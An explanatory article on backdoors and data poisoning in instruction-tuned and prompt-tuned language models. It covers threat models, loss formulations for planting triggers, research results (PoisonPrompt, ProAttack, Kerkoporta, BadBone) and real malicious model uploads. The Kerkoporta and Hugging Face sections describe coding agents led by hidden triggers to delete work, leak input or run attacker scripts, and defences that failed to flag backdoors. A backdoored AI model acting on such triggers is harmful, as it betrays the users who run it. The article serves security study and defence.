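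The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 78% of comparisons, they also preferred the largest InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data, but InstructGPT had reinforcement learning as well as different data. Comparing the FLAN version with the model from the first step better isolates the effect of the data, since both came from the same GPT-3 by supervised training alone. The FLAN version won only about 30% of the time, although it had trained on roughly a million examples. The test prompts came from customers of the same service as many of the 13,000 examples from the first step, which favoured the model trained on them. Even so, a few thousand well-chosen examples can greatly change a very large model's behaviour.

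InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. More than 96% of the data was English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise code and answer questions about it. Ouyang and colleagues support this with individual examples rather than a measured success rate, so the evidence is weaker than FLAN's results on held-out groups.

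### Where the records come from

FLAN reused academic datasets, while OpenAI paid about 40 contractors and used prompts that customers had typed into its test website. Good records are expensive, so other organisations often crowdsource them, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instructions as Backdoors*. Having another model write the records is cheaper still. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, use Alpaca, a popular set of 52,000 records generated by an OpenAI model.

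Large datasets now combine these sources. The instruction-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct has 2,152,112 prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues list the source of each part. Grouped by subject, the set looks like this:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Conversation and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
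| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Use of tools | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Many languages | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Other, mostly from FLAN | 95,050 | 4.4% |

The conversation prompts include 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Where the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5, the team replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. In about 200,000 of the tool-use records, language models wrote the user's question, the tool's results and the answer. A single record can therefore depend on a stranger's question, a company's model and the program that combined them.

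The team removed records with unclear licences, answers that mentioned other model developers, excessive repetition, and text that overlapped with its test questions. These checks improve quality and keep the tests fair, but a carefully written poisoned example would have none of these faults.

The team trained Olmo 3 Instruct from a version that had already trained on about 2.3 million records containing written-out reasoning, rather than from the base model, because this raised the average test score by 3.3 points.

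To decide which records to include, the team trained an older Olmo model on 100,000 mixed records, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 records of one kind added. Adding records with precise instructions raised the score on a test of following such instructions from 61.7 to 74.1, and the score on school mathematics from 30.1 to 42.2. Adding safety records lowered the score on a programming test from 23.2 to 14.0. Training on records for one task can therefore improve or worsen a model's performance on another.

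### Wanted and unwanted conditions

Instruction tuning teaches a model conditional behaviour of the form "when the user asks for X, do Y". For example, the model should call a tool if the system message describes a suitable one, and refuse if the request is dangerous. Some of these conditions are narrow. The reasoning dataset for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 290 "identity prompts" among its 2.3 million records, presumably to teach the model what to say when someone asks who made it. A backdoor has the same structure, with a trigger in place of X and the attacker's target behaviour in place of Y.

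The mathematics is the same too. If a share ε of the records is poisoned, the average loss over the dataset is

L = (1 − ε) L_clean + ε L_poisoned

Both terms use the same formula, and training lowers their sum. If the trigger appears only in poisoned examples, the model can make its answer depend on the trigger, which lowers the second term without raising the first. The model can still do well on ordinary inputs because the clean examples train it to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Kim and Lee write that a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs with the standard loss learns to associate the trigger with the malicious behaviour. The attacker doesn't need a special training method or access to the training program.

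Any supervised training ties outputs to features of the input, so backdoors are not unique to instruction tuning. Researchers put triggers into simple text classifiers before instruction tuning became popular. For example, a spam filter trained on poisoned emails can learn to pass every message that contains a certain word. The shared loss function alone doesn't show that instruction tuning is more exposed than other kinds of training.

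A backdoor can affect more tasks in an instruction-tuned model than in a single-task classifier such as a spam filter, where it can only cause wrong decisions about spam. An instruction-tuned model uses the same weights for translation, programming, advice and other tasks, and developers choose its training data so that what it learns on some tasks will apply to others. FLAN's results on groups of tasks held out of training show that this works for useful behaviour. That doesn't guarantee that a trigger will spread in the same way, but Xu and colleagues report that models with a backdoor from one dataset also responded to the trigger on 15 others. An attacker may therefore not need to poison every task that the backdoor is meant to affect.

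Even behaviour that developers want spreads only to a limited extent. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 81.7 on IFEval, a precise-instruction test that its team used during development, and 27.4 on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar kinds of instructions. Part of the gap must come from IFBench being harder, since Qwen 3 8B, a similar-sized model from another developer, had a similar gap, scoring 86.3 and 29.3. Researchers therefore need to measure how far a backdoor spreads for each attack. A backdoor in a soft prompt has less scope to spread, because people normally train a soft prompt for a single task.

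## Who could tamper with the two stages

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor in a developer's model by getting poisoned examples into the training data, or by training a model and persuading the developer to install it. Both routes are possible for prompt tuning and instruction tuning, but the second is better documented. Criminals have repeatedly published harmful model files for others to download, whereas researchers usually assume that an attacker can reach a developer's training data.

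### Supplying data and supplying a trained file

An attacker who only supplies data leaves most decisions to the victim, who picks the model, the other examples, the learning rate and the tokens that count in the loss. The attacker can test the attack on a similar model, but can't test the victim's model before its release or fix a failed attempt. The victim also has the poisoned examples as readable text and can search them if the model later misbehaves.

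An attacker who does the training makes all of these decisions, can keep retraining until the backdoor works, and can give the victim the trained parameters without showing anyone the training data.

Papers tend to use "data poisoning" both for attackers who only contribute training data and for those who also train and publish the model. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) puts backdoors into models that write and run code. It describes an attacker who poisons a fine-tuning dataset, but this attacker also runs the training and publishes the finished model. For the poisoned examples, the team computed the loss only on what the model wrote after the trigger. They then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage that the first round of training had done to the model's programming ability. Someone who only contributed records to another person's dataset could do neither,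 so the experiment is weak evidence about dishonest contributors, though it is good evidence of what a dishonest publisher can achieve.

The table lists five ways in.

| Way in | Who trains | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to a public dataset | Victim | Some records, or parts of them | Which datasets developers use and what their filters remove | Maintainers of the dataset, its other users, the developer |
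| Working for a data contractor | Victim | A batch of instructions and answers | The brief, and how reviewers check the work | Reviewers at the contractor and the developer |
| Uploading data to a fine-tuning service | The service | All the examples and perhaps a few settings | The service's format and rules | The service |
| Publishing a soft prompt, adapter or fine-tuned model | Attacker | All the data and the training | The base model, and how victims will run the file | The hosting site, people who download the file |
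| Supplying a compromised base model | Attacker | The whole model before anyone adapts it | How others are likely to train it further | Anyone who examines or builds on the model |

Li and colleagues sort these attacks by when they happen. The base model can be compromised before fine-tuning, poisoned data or a malicious fine-tuning service can introduce a backdoor during it, and a malicious adapter can be added afterwards. The timing affects who can catch the attack. A developer who inspects every training record will still miss a backdoor that was already in the base model.

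### Getting examples into someone else's data

Strangers' chatbot conversations can become training data. Olmo 3's dataset, for example, includes prompts from WildChat. A chatbot user writes only the prompt, though an attacker might coax the chatbot into giving the desired answer. A developer may then replace that answer, as the Olmo team did with answers from older models, and keep only the planted prompt. A volunteer project that also lets people write answers gives an attacker more control, but other volunteers can read what the attacker wrote.

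Attackers can also tamper with the training data for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. Developers increasingly run a strong model on live websites and then train a cheaper model on the record of what it did. The owner of a website that the strong model visits can therefore put text into the training data without submitting anything to a dataset. This attacker controls what the strong model reads, but must also get it to produce the target behaviour.

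A contract worker writes the instruction, the answer or both, using a brief that explains what the developer wants. If the roughly 40 contractors who wrote InstructGPT's 13,000 example answers shared the work equally, each wrote about 325, or 2.5% of the set. The same 325 records would be 0.015% of the Olmo 3 Instruct data. A dishonest worker could therefore have written a much larger share of an early instruction dataset than of a large modern one. The worker also risks being caught, since the employer can trace a suspicious answer to the person who wrote it.

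It is uncertain how practical this would be. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2023), who concluded that an attacker could feasibly alter parts of the public web that developers use for pretraining. Souly and colleagues don't claim the same for fine-tuning data, where they say the question is less well studied. Their experiments assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples in any way. That assumption is reasonable for studying what poisoned examples do, but the experiments can't show how hard it is to get such examples past a contractor's reviewers.

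Prompt tuning is less exposed to poisoned public datasets, because a company usually trains a soft prompt on its own examples of one task. Outsiders may still write some of those examples. If a company tunes a soft prompt to sort complaints by department, customers write the complaints and staff label them. A customer could send many billing complaints that contain the same odd word, and honest staff would label them "billing". The soft prompt might then make the model send any complaint with that word to billing. But the attacker can use only labels that honest staff would give the complaints, and so many similar messages might make the staff suspicious.

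### Uploading data to a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial model by uploading examples, without giving them the weights. Li and colleagues describe an attacker in this setting who can only upload data and observe the tuned model's answers.

A customer who uploads poisoned data to a tuning service normally gets a private version of the model, while everyone else keeps using the original. To harm other people, the attacker has to get them to use the private version, perhaps by running it as a chatbot on a website or by tuning it for a client as a freelancer. An honest customer can also upload a poisoned dataset that they downloaded elsewhere, without knowing it is poisoned. In that case, the attacker is whoever supplied the data, the customer is a victim, and the service only runs the training.

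Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning attacks, in which a trigger switches off a model's refusals, on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's checks at the time, if any, did not stop the training. But GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and the result does not show how a service would handle the same upload now.

### Publishing a trained file

A publisher of trained files has more control than any supplier of data, and the programs that use these files now include coding agents, which read and edit a user's files and run commands on the user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), posted on Microsoft's security blog on 12 November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. Minnich, Bullwinkel and Severi worked on both this post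 and *Kerkoporta*, which examines the checkpoint route in detail.

The models in that experiment had 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary user's machine. Syros and colleagues trained them to give a harmful command when a trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a project file. The commands deleted the user's work, leaked what the user typed or let an outsider connect to the computer. After the repair stage, the attack success rate was 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger one.

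The attacker must know how the agent's harness works. A harness is the program that passes text to the model, offers it tools and carries out its commands. Anyone can easily learn how one works by running it with their own model and recording everything it sends. After publishing the model, however, the attacker can't control who downloads it or which harness they use. Syros and colleagues therefore trained a backdoor on examples in the format of one harness, Claude Code, and tested it in three.

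| Harness | Attack success rate, 4-billion model | Attack success rate, 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex expects commands in a different form, which probably explains the lower rates. An attacker who wants to reach many users would have to accept these lower rates or prepare for several harnesses. The team also trained a version that worked only in Claude Code and stayed inactive in Pi, so an attacker could instead target one product's users.

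The attack didn't need a large laboratory, since poisoning each model took one data-centre processor and the repair stage took four. But it required skill, because simple poisoning made the models worse at programming and repairing them took a separate reinforcement learning set-up. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than ordinary chat models, although they expect it to become easier as tools improve.

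They also argue that a tampered model can outperform the clean one, which would give people a reason to download it. The smaller model did so on one of two programming tests, where its score rose from 31.0 before tampering to 35.6 after the repair. On the other test, its score fell from 42.9 to 40.9. The larger model scored below its clean version on both tests, by 4.4 and 7.0 points, partly because more of its attempts ran out of time. A careful user with both versions might notice a gap that large, but someone who downloads a stranger's model often has only that version and the stranger's description of it.

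After publishing the model, the attacker still has to get the trigger to it. Syros and colleagues planted theirs in copies of five open-source projects. A real attacker would need a way to get text into files that the victim's agent will read, which may be easier with a public project than with a company's private code. This step is trivial with other backdoors. For example, if a company sorts its email with a tampered spam filter, the attacker can send it an email containing the trigger.

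A soft prompt or an adapter takes fewer resources to publish than a whole model, but it has fewer possible victims because each file works with only one base model. Attackers are more likely to choose an adapter, since few people now use soft prompts. Users also often merge an adapter into the model's weights, after which they can't undo the attack by deleting the adapter file unless they kept the original model.

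### Compromised base models and stolen accounts

A compromised base model reaches the most people, because everyone who adapts it starts from the tampered weights. Training one from scratch is expensive, but an attacker can avoid most of the cost by tampering with a good open model and releasing the result for others to adapt. The attacker can't predict what later users will train it on, however, and so can't be sure the backdoor will survive. Prompt tuning removes part of this uncertainty because the backdoor stays in the frozen model, although the soft prompt may affect how the model responds to the trigger.

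People may be wary of a base model from an unknown publisher, but an attacker who can alter a well-known publisher's files doesn't have to win their trust. In 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI research team had accidentally given the public access to a whole storage account. According to Cybernews' *Microsoft AI research team allegedly leaks 38TB of private data*, outsiders could have overwritten its files, including AI models Microsoft was sharing publicly, before Microsoft closed the access.

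Thieves also go after the credentials that protect such files. On 17 November 2026, someone published two altered versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, a package that programmers download about 190,000 times a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the added code copied passwords and access keys from developers' computers, including Hugging Face credentials. The attacker uploaded the second version after the download site had blocked the first. A stolen key with permission to upload would let the thief replace a trusted model.

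An attacker with that kind of access might not need fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

### Cases outside research

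Real attackers have used model-sharing sites mainly to spread ordinary malware. heise online's article *Hugging Face* describes models that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded them. In another case, somebody posted a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face to distribute a program that steals information from Windows machines. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports about 244,000 downloads before the site removed it. HiddenLayer, the security company that investigated, suspects that the attackers inflated this number to make the file look popular.

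A case from November 2026 comes closer to a backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how they worked. Two of the model files had a Windows program added at the end that could spy on and control a computer. Their chat templates, which format each conversation for the model, made the model begin its answers with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three models' templates checked the user's message for a common phrase and, when it appeared, added an instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

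The attacker behind the first pair uploaded them with harmless templates and replaced the templates four days after creating the repositories. Attackers can therefore sometimes change a model after publishing it, and later visitors may download something different from what early reviewers saw. Anyone who had already downloaded the file had the hidden program but not the template that would have activated it. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

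"Victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong a word for 2,428 downloads, because loading the files did no harm by itself. Users could be harmed only if they pasted the model's odd command into a terminal or had given an agent permission to run commands.

The three models that responded to a phrase had a trigger and a target behaviour, and they would have seemed normal without the phrase. But they did not have a trained backdoor, because the attacker had written the malicious rule into the template as readable text, much as in the attacks on customised chatbots. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code. These five models and the earlier malware cases are examples of code tampering.

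Ordinary malware may appeal to criminals because it requires no model training and can start stealing passwords as soon as somebody runs it. A trained backdoor takes more work and is useful only if the trigger later reaches the right victim. It might suit a patient attacker with a particular target, who would also be harder to catch. Düzgün's method examined chat templates and looked for extra data at the end of files, without running any model. It would miss a backdoor that existed only in a model's trained weights, so the figure of five malicious models in 3.27 million can't be used to estimate how many trained backdoors people have already downloaded.

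## How prompt tuning can carry a backdoor

A prompt-tuned system can have a backdoor for three reasons. An attacker may have trained and published the soft prompt, a victim may have trained it on poisoned data, or the frozen model may already have been compromised, even if the soft prompt is clean. The evidence for each case has to be judged separately, because the attacker controls different things and training changes different parameters.

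### When the attacker trains the soft prompt

An attacker who trains a soft prompt wants it to do its advertised job on ordinary inputs and to produce the target behaviour on triggered ones. The loss therefore has two parts:

L(P) = L_clean(P) + λ L_trigger(P)

L_clean is the usual prompt-tuning loss, averaged over ordinary inputs with their correct answers. L_trigger is the same loss averaged over inputs that contain the trigger, with the attacker's target answer in place of the correct one. The number λ sets how much L_trigger counts. At λ = 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large λ, the soft prompt would respond to the trigger but perform poorly on ordinary inputs.

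An attacker who runs the training can choose any value of λ, but one who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's dataset has little control over it. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, standard training gives them a weight of ε/(1 − ε) relative to the clean ones, or about 0.05 when 5% are poisoned.

A soft prompt of 20 vectors can encode both a task and a backdoor because the frozen model already has most of the abilities needed. It can distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and its layers carry information about which words are in the text. The soft prompt only has to change how strongly the review's sentiment and particular words affect the answer.

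A toy classifier shows why the two aims need not conflict. Let m be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The frozen model computes m and t, and the soft prompt sets two numbers, a and b, in the score for the answer "positive":

s = a·m + b·t

With a = 3 and b = 6, the probabilities 1/(1 + e^(−s)) are as follows.

| Review | Score | Probability of "positive" |
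|---|---|---|
| Favourable, no trigger | 3 | 95% |
| Unfavourable, no trigger | −3 | 5% |
| Unfavourable, with trigger | 3 | 95% |

On clean reviews t is zero, so b has no effect and the slope of L_clean with respect to b is zero. Training can therefore set b to whatever value makes the trigger work best without hurting the ordinary task. A real model doesn't fully separate the trigger from the ordinary task, and a change that strengthens the trigger may also change some answers on clean reviews. But its layers still let the effect of a fixed soft prompt depend on the words that follow it.

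Yao and colleagues kept the model frozen in their PoisonPrompt experiments, and they describe planting a backdoor in a short prompt as difficult. They made it easier in two ways. First, they chose target words that already had a high probability of filling the blank in the model's input, excluding the task's own answer words. Second, they searched for the trigger while training the prompt, using gradients to find the words that most increased the probability of the target words. The soft prompt therefore did not have to link an arbitrary trigger to an unlikely answer.

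The team tested BERT, RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on six datasets covering film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences or questions. They used soft prompts with 10 to 32 positions and poisoned 5% of the training examples. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in every test. One dataset, MNLI, requires a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MNLI, the attack on LLaMA succeeded 100% of the time with both kinds of trained vectors, the paper's "Prompt-Tuning" and P-tuning v2, and 93.2% of the time with the real words that AutoPrompt selects.

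Clean accuracy fell by less than 10% in every case, and it fell less for soft prompts than for AutoPrompt. Someone who could compare the prompt with one that has no backdoor would be able to notice a loss close to 10%. Some AutoPrompt versions did the ordinary task poorly but still had a high attack success rate, probably because reacting to a fixed set of words is easier than judging how two sentences relate.

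These figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the soft prompt. The paper compares clean and backdoored prompts on accuracy, but gives attack success only for the backdoored ones. Words found by gradient search can sometimes push an untampered model towards a chosen output too, so the paper should also have reported how often the same triggers work with a clean prompt. The attack's target words are also unusual because they are not among the task's answers, so a program that expects "positive" or "negative" might reject them.

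BadPrompt, the attack by Cai and colleagues, is weaker evidence about soft prompts because its objective trains the language model's weights along with the prompt. It does show how hard it is to combine a high attack success rate with high clean accuracy when data is scarce. The team used RoBERTa-large and five small classification tasks, with 16 training examples per class. Two older attacks they tested for comparison had the highest attack success rates, but their clean accuracy on the two-class tasks was only about 50%, no better than guessing.

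Cai and colleagues avoided this by choosing the triggers more carefully. They took groups of words from training examples that already had the target label, kept the groups that a clean model most confidently assigned to that label, and dropped any that resembled examples of other classes. They then picked a different trigger for each input. Across the five tasks and two prompt methods, clean accuracy was 85.0% to 92.2% and attack success was 89.4% to 99.2%. On film reviews with one of the methods, picking triggers at random from the candidates reduced attack success from 97.1% to 79.5%. But words that strongly suggest "positive" to a clean model may sway it without poisoning, so part of the success may come from the ordinary meaning of the triggers.

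These results all come from old models. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and fill in blanks instead of holding conversations, and the first LLaMA came out in early 2023. There seems to be no comparable test of a backdoored soft prompt on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models might be easier targets, since larger models need fewer vectors to steer them and instruction tuning makes soft prompts more effective. However, this is an inference from prompt tuning without backdoors, and it applies best to short answers. It is an open question whether a soft prompt could make a current chat model write faulty code when a trigger appears.

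*BadPromptFL* (2025) extends the idea to models that handle images and text together. It studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared soft prompt without showing each other their data. Each trains its own copy, and the system combines the copies. In the attack, dishonest participants train a trigger and a soft prompt together, then submit the prompt. The combined prompt carries the backdoor to the honest participants, while the model's parameters stay unchanged. An attacker may therefore not need to persuade a victim to download a stranger's file if the victim already accepts contributions from partners.

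### When the victim trains on poisoned data

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents ProAttack, a backdoor attack whose trigger is the written question that accompanies each review. The attacker therefore doesn't need to add odd words to the reviews. ProAttack is a form of clean-label poisoning, in which every example keeps its correct label. A victim who trains on other people's data won't detect it by looking for wrong labels, such as a hostile review marked "positive".

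An attacker could take 1,000 correctly labelled film reviews, half of them favourable, and attach a special question to 100 of the favourable ones and an ordinary question to the other 900. Both questions ask for the reviewer's opinion. But every review with the special question is favourable, compared with 400 of the other 900 (44%), so the model can learn to associate that question with the label "positive". It may then label a hostile review "positive" if it comes with the special question.

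The original experiments used prompt-based fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights. With plenty of data, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics for two sizes of BERT. Clean accuracy was never more than 0.3 points below that of a model trained on clean prompts.

The damage was easier to see with little data. Across five tasks and four models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, attack success ranged from 83% to 100%. On film reviews, however, clean accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower than with prompts without a backdoor for all four models. With GPT-Neo, six poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 95% on four of the five tasks, but only 64% on the fifth, another set of film reviews. Six examples are nearly a fifth of the 32 in the two-class film-review task.

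ProAttack is hard to use in practice because the developer usually writes the question. If the developer uses the special question for every input, the classifier will always give the same answer and somebody will notice. If the developer uses a different question, the attacker has to get the special one into the input, perhaps by including it in a review. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) also found that part of the special question, or a similar question, could set off the backdoor. Near-trigger accuracy can therefore be poor, and an innocent change of wording might expose the attack.

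Zhao, Wen and colleagues tried two defences that change the text before the model reads it. ONION removes words that make a sentence look improbable, and SCPD rewrites the sentence with a fixed grammatical structure. The table gives attack success rates for the larger BERT.

| Task | No defence | ONION | SCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.9% | 81.4% | 31.9% |
| Offensive posts | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
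| News topics | 99.0% | 54.8% | 21.2% |

ProAttack evaded both defences on offensive posts, but SCPD stopped most of the attacks on the other two tasks, so the paper's conclusion that ProAttack can evade both defences is too strong for those tasks. SCPD also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 16 points, so some of the remaining attacks counted as successful would be ordinary mistakes by the model.

In later tests, training fewer parameters weakened the attack. According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the ProAttack researchers found that LoRA substantially reduced attack success while largely preserving accuracy on clean inputs. Prompt tuning and VeRA, another method that trains few parameters, had similar effects. Attack success rose again when the researchers raised LoRA's rank, which increases the number of trained parameters.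 They attribute this to a small set of trained parameters having less capacity to link the trigger to the target label. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, cautions that the best rank depends on the task.

### Why the two results do not conflict

PoisonPrompt put a backdoor into a soft prompt, while the later ProAttack tests used prompt tuning to weaken a backdoor. The experiments differ in purpose as well as in the number of trained parameters.

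| | PoisonPrompt | ProAttack, original tests | ProAttack, later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | Attacker | Victim | Victim |
| Trigger | Words found during training | A question fixed beforehand | A question fixed beforehand |
| Answers in poisoned examples | The attacker's target words | Correct labels | Correct labels |
| What training changes | The prompt | The model's weights | A soft prompt or a small adapter |
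| Attack success | Over 90% | 83% to 100% | Much lower |

Whether the poisoned examples are labelled correctly probably matters a great deal. Suppose a soft prompt has already learned to classify reviews and gives the right label a probability of 0.95. A favourable review with the trigger question and its correct label has a loss of only 0.05, so learning what the question means could reduce the loss very little. If the attacker had instead added the question to a hostile review and labelled it "positive", the model would give that label a probability of 0.05 and the loss would be 3.0. The slope of the loss with respect to the label's score is p − 1, where p is the label's probability, so it would be −0.95 instead of −0.05, or 19 times as steep. Learning the task is enough to lower the loss on correctly labelled examples, but the main way to lower it on mislabelled ones is to learn the trigger.

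When all of a model's weights are trained, it may still learn the trigger, because it has many more ways to reduce the small remaining loss. It may also learn the trigger before it has learned the task. A soft prompt has fewer ways to do either. PoisonPrompt's attacker could make up for this by adapting the trigger to the prompt, but an attacker who only supplies data has to choose the trigger before the victim starts training.

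This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments changed one factor at a time. In the most useful missing test, a victim would train a soft prompt with ordinary settings on poisoned examples with wrong labels. The ProAttack researchers designed their LoRA defence for poisoned examples with correct labels and say its performance against wrong labels needs further study. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that used prefix tuning to plant backdoors in models that summarise and generate text. Training only a small set of vectors therefore does not guarantee safety, although prefix tuning trains more vectors than prompt tuning does.

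The ProAttack result is mildly reassuring for the company whose customers might plant an odd word in their billing complaints, because prompt tuning seems to resist that combination of clean labels and a fixed trigger best. A dishonest employee who can change the labels is a greater danger.

A backdoor may also persist when a company keeps updating its prompts. Nguyen, Tran and Ho study continual learning, in which a system learns from one data supplier after another without storing their private data for long. Prompt-based methods are good at retaining what was learned earlier, and the researchers warn that they might also retain the effects of poisoned data. By the time anyone suspects an attack, the company may no longer have the examples to inspect.

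### When the frozen model is already compromised

A victim can train a soft prompt on clean data and still end up with a backdoor if the underlying model has one. Prompt tuning changes only the soft prompt P and not the weights θ, so any link the weights store between a trigger and a behaviour remains. Full fine-tuning changes the weights and may accidentally damage the link, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

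Tuning the soft prompt on clean data also doesn't train it to counteract the backdoor, because the loss measures only how the system answers inputs without the trigger. Two soft prompts that do equally well on those inputs have the same loss, even if one happens to suppress the backdoor and the other doesn't. Deleting the soft prompt doesn't help either, because the backdoor here is in the model.

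Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They trained backdoors into the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then adapted the models on clean film reviews. In one setting the attacker knew only the task and planted the backdoor using a different set of reviews, while in the other the attacker had the victim's own dataset. These are the attack success rates for LLaMA after adaptation.

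| Trigger | Attacker knows the task: full fine-tuning | Attacker knows the task: prompt tuning | Attacker has the dataset: full fine-tuning | Attacker has the dataset: prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 47.2% | 95.1% | 92.3% | 99.6% |

Prompt tuning left the backdoor almost intact in every case. Full fine-tuning weakened it considerably when the attacker knew only the task, but two of the three backdoors survived when the attacker had the dataset. Full fine-tuning is therefore more likely than prompt tuning to remove a backdoor, but it does not do so reliably.

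A backdoor in frozen weights can still stop working, because vectors outside the weights can change how the model responds to a trigger. When the attacker knew only the task, average attack success on RoBERTa was 90% after the original P-tuning and 59% after P-tuning v2. P-tuning v2 trains vectors at every layer, so it has more chances to interfere with the backdoor than an ordinary soft prompt does. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to P-tuning v2's larger number of trained parameters.

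This result and the later ProAttack tests support opposite conclusions about the safety of prompt tuning, but the same mechanism explains both. Training few parameters makes it harder for a model to learn a backdoor from poisoned data and harder to unlearn one it already has. Whether prompt tuning is safer therefore depends on whether a developer has more reason to trust the data or the base model.

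### BadBone and backdoors that wait for a prompt

The backdoors in those language models existed before adaptation, so anyone who knew the trigger could have found them by testing the downloaded model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that is meant to stay inactive until the victim has trained a prompt. They demonstrated it on image classifiers. In their main experiments, the prompt is a trained border of pixels around each image, and the classifier stays frozen. A fixed table maps some of the classifier's original labels to labels for the new task.

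The attacker is the model's publisher and can't influence the victim's prompt, so has to anticipate it. The attack alternates between two steps. The attacker trains a prompt on data like the victim's, as the victim would, then freezes that prompt and trains the model's weights to respond to the trigger when the prompt is present. The loss for the weights has three parts:

L(θ) = γ L_trigger + β L_clean + α L_pre

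L_trigger and L_clean have the same roles as before, now with the simulated prompt attached. L_pre measures how well the model still does its original task without a prompt, and γ, β and α are weights. Training a small model with L_trigger alone gave 100% attack success, but accuracy was about 10% on the new ten-class task, no better than guessing, and 3% on the original task. Without L_pre, the model did well on the new task but scored only 6% on the original one, so anyone who tested the downloaded model would have rejected it.

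With all three parts, the attack on a ResNet50 classifier succeeded 98.66% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A clean model with a prompt chose the target class for 12.44% of triggered pictures, so the rise from 12.44% to 98.66% is the fair measure of the attack's effect. Before anyone had added a prompt, the tampered model's attack success rate was 0.10%, the same as a clean model's. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 98.66% because it was measured on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a model would be expected to choose the target class 0.10% of the time by chance.

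The comparison also varies both the prompt and the pictures. It shows that the trigger has no effect on ImageNet pictures without a prompt, but not that the prompt alone activates the backdoor. The model may have learned to react to the trigger in CIFAR-10 pictures, whatever surrounds them. Running triggered CIFAR-10 pictures through the model without a prompt would help to settle this. When Yang and colleagues put the trained pixels in a patch on the picture instead of a border, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time on a smaller classifier. This makes the attack more practical, because the victim need not use the kind of prompt the attacker expected, but it also shows that the backdoor does not depend on a very exact kind of prompt.

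The tampering lowered ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 72.03%, a drop that a buyer could detect by repeating the published test. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy with a prompt from 51.58% to 91.04%, because the attacker's training had included similar images. A victim would probably welcome this increase rather than suspect tampering.

Neural Cleanse and ABS, two programs that look for signs of tampering in image classifiers, flagged none of the six compromised models in the study. Yang and colleagues ran these detectors with the learned prompt attached, so only the trigger was missing, which is normal for any backdoor detector. The backdoor's inactive state without the prompt therefore doesn't explain why the detectors missed it, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the backdoor was dormant during the checks,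 and the paper gives a similar explanation.

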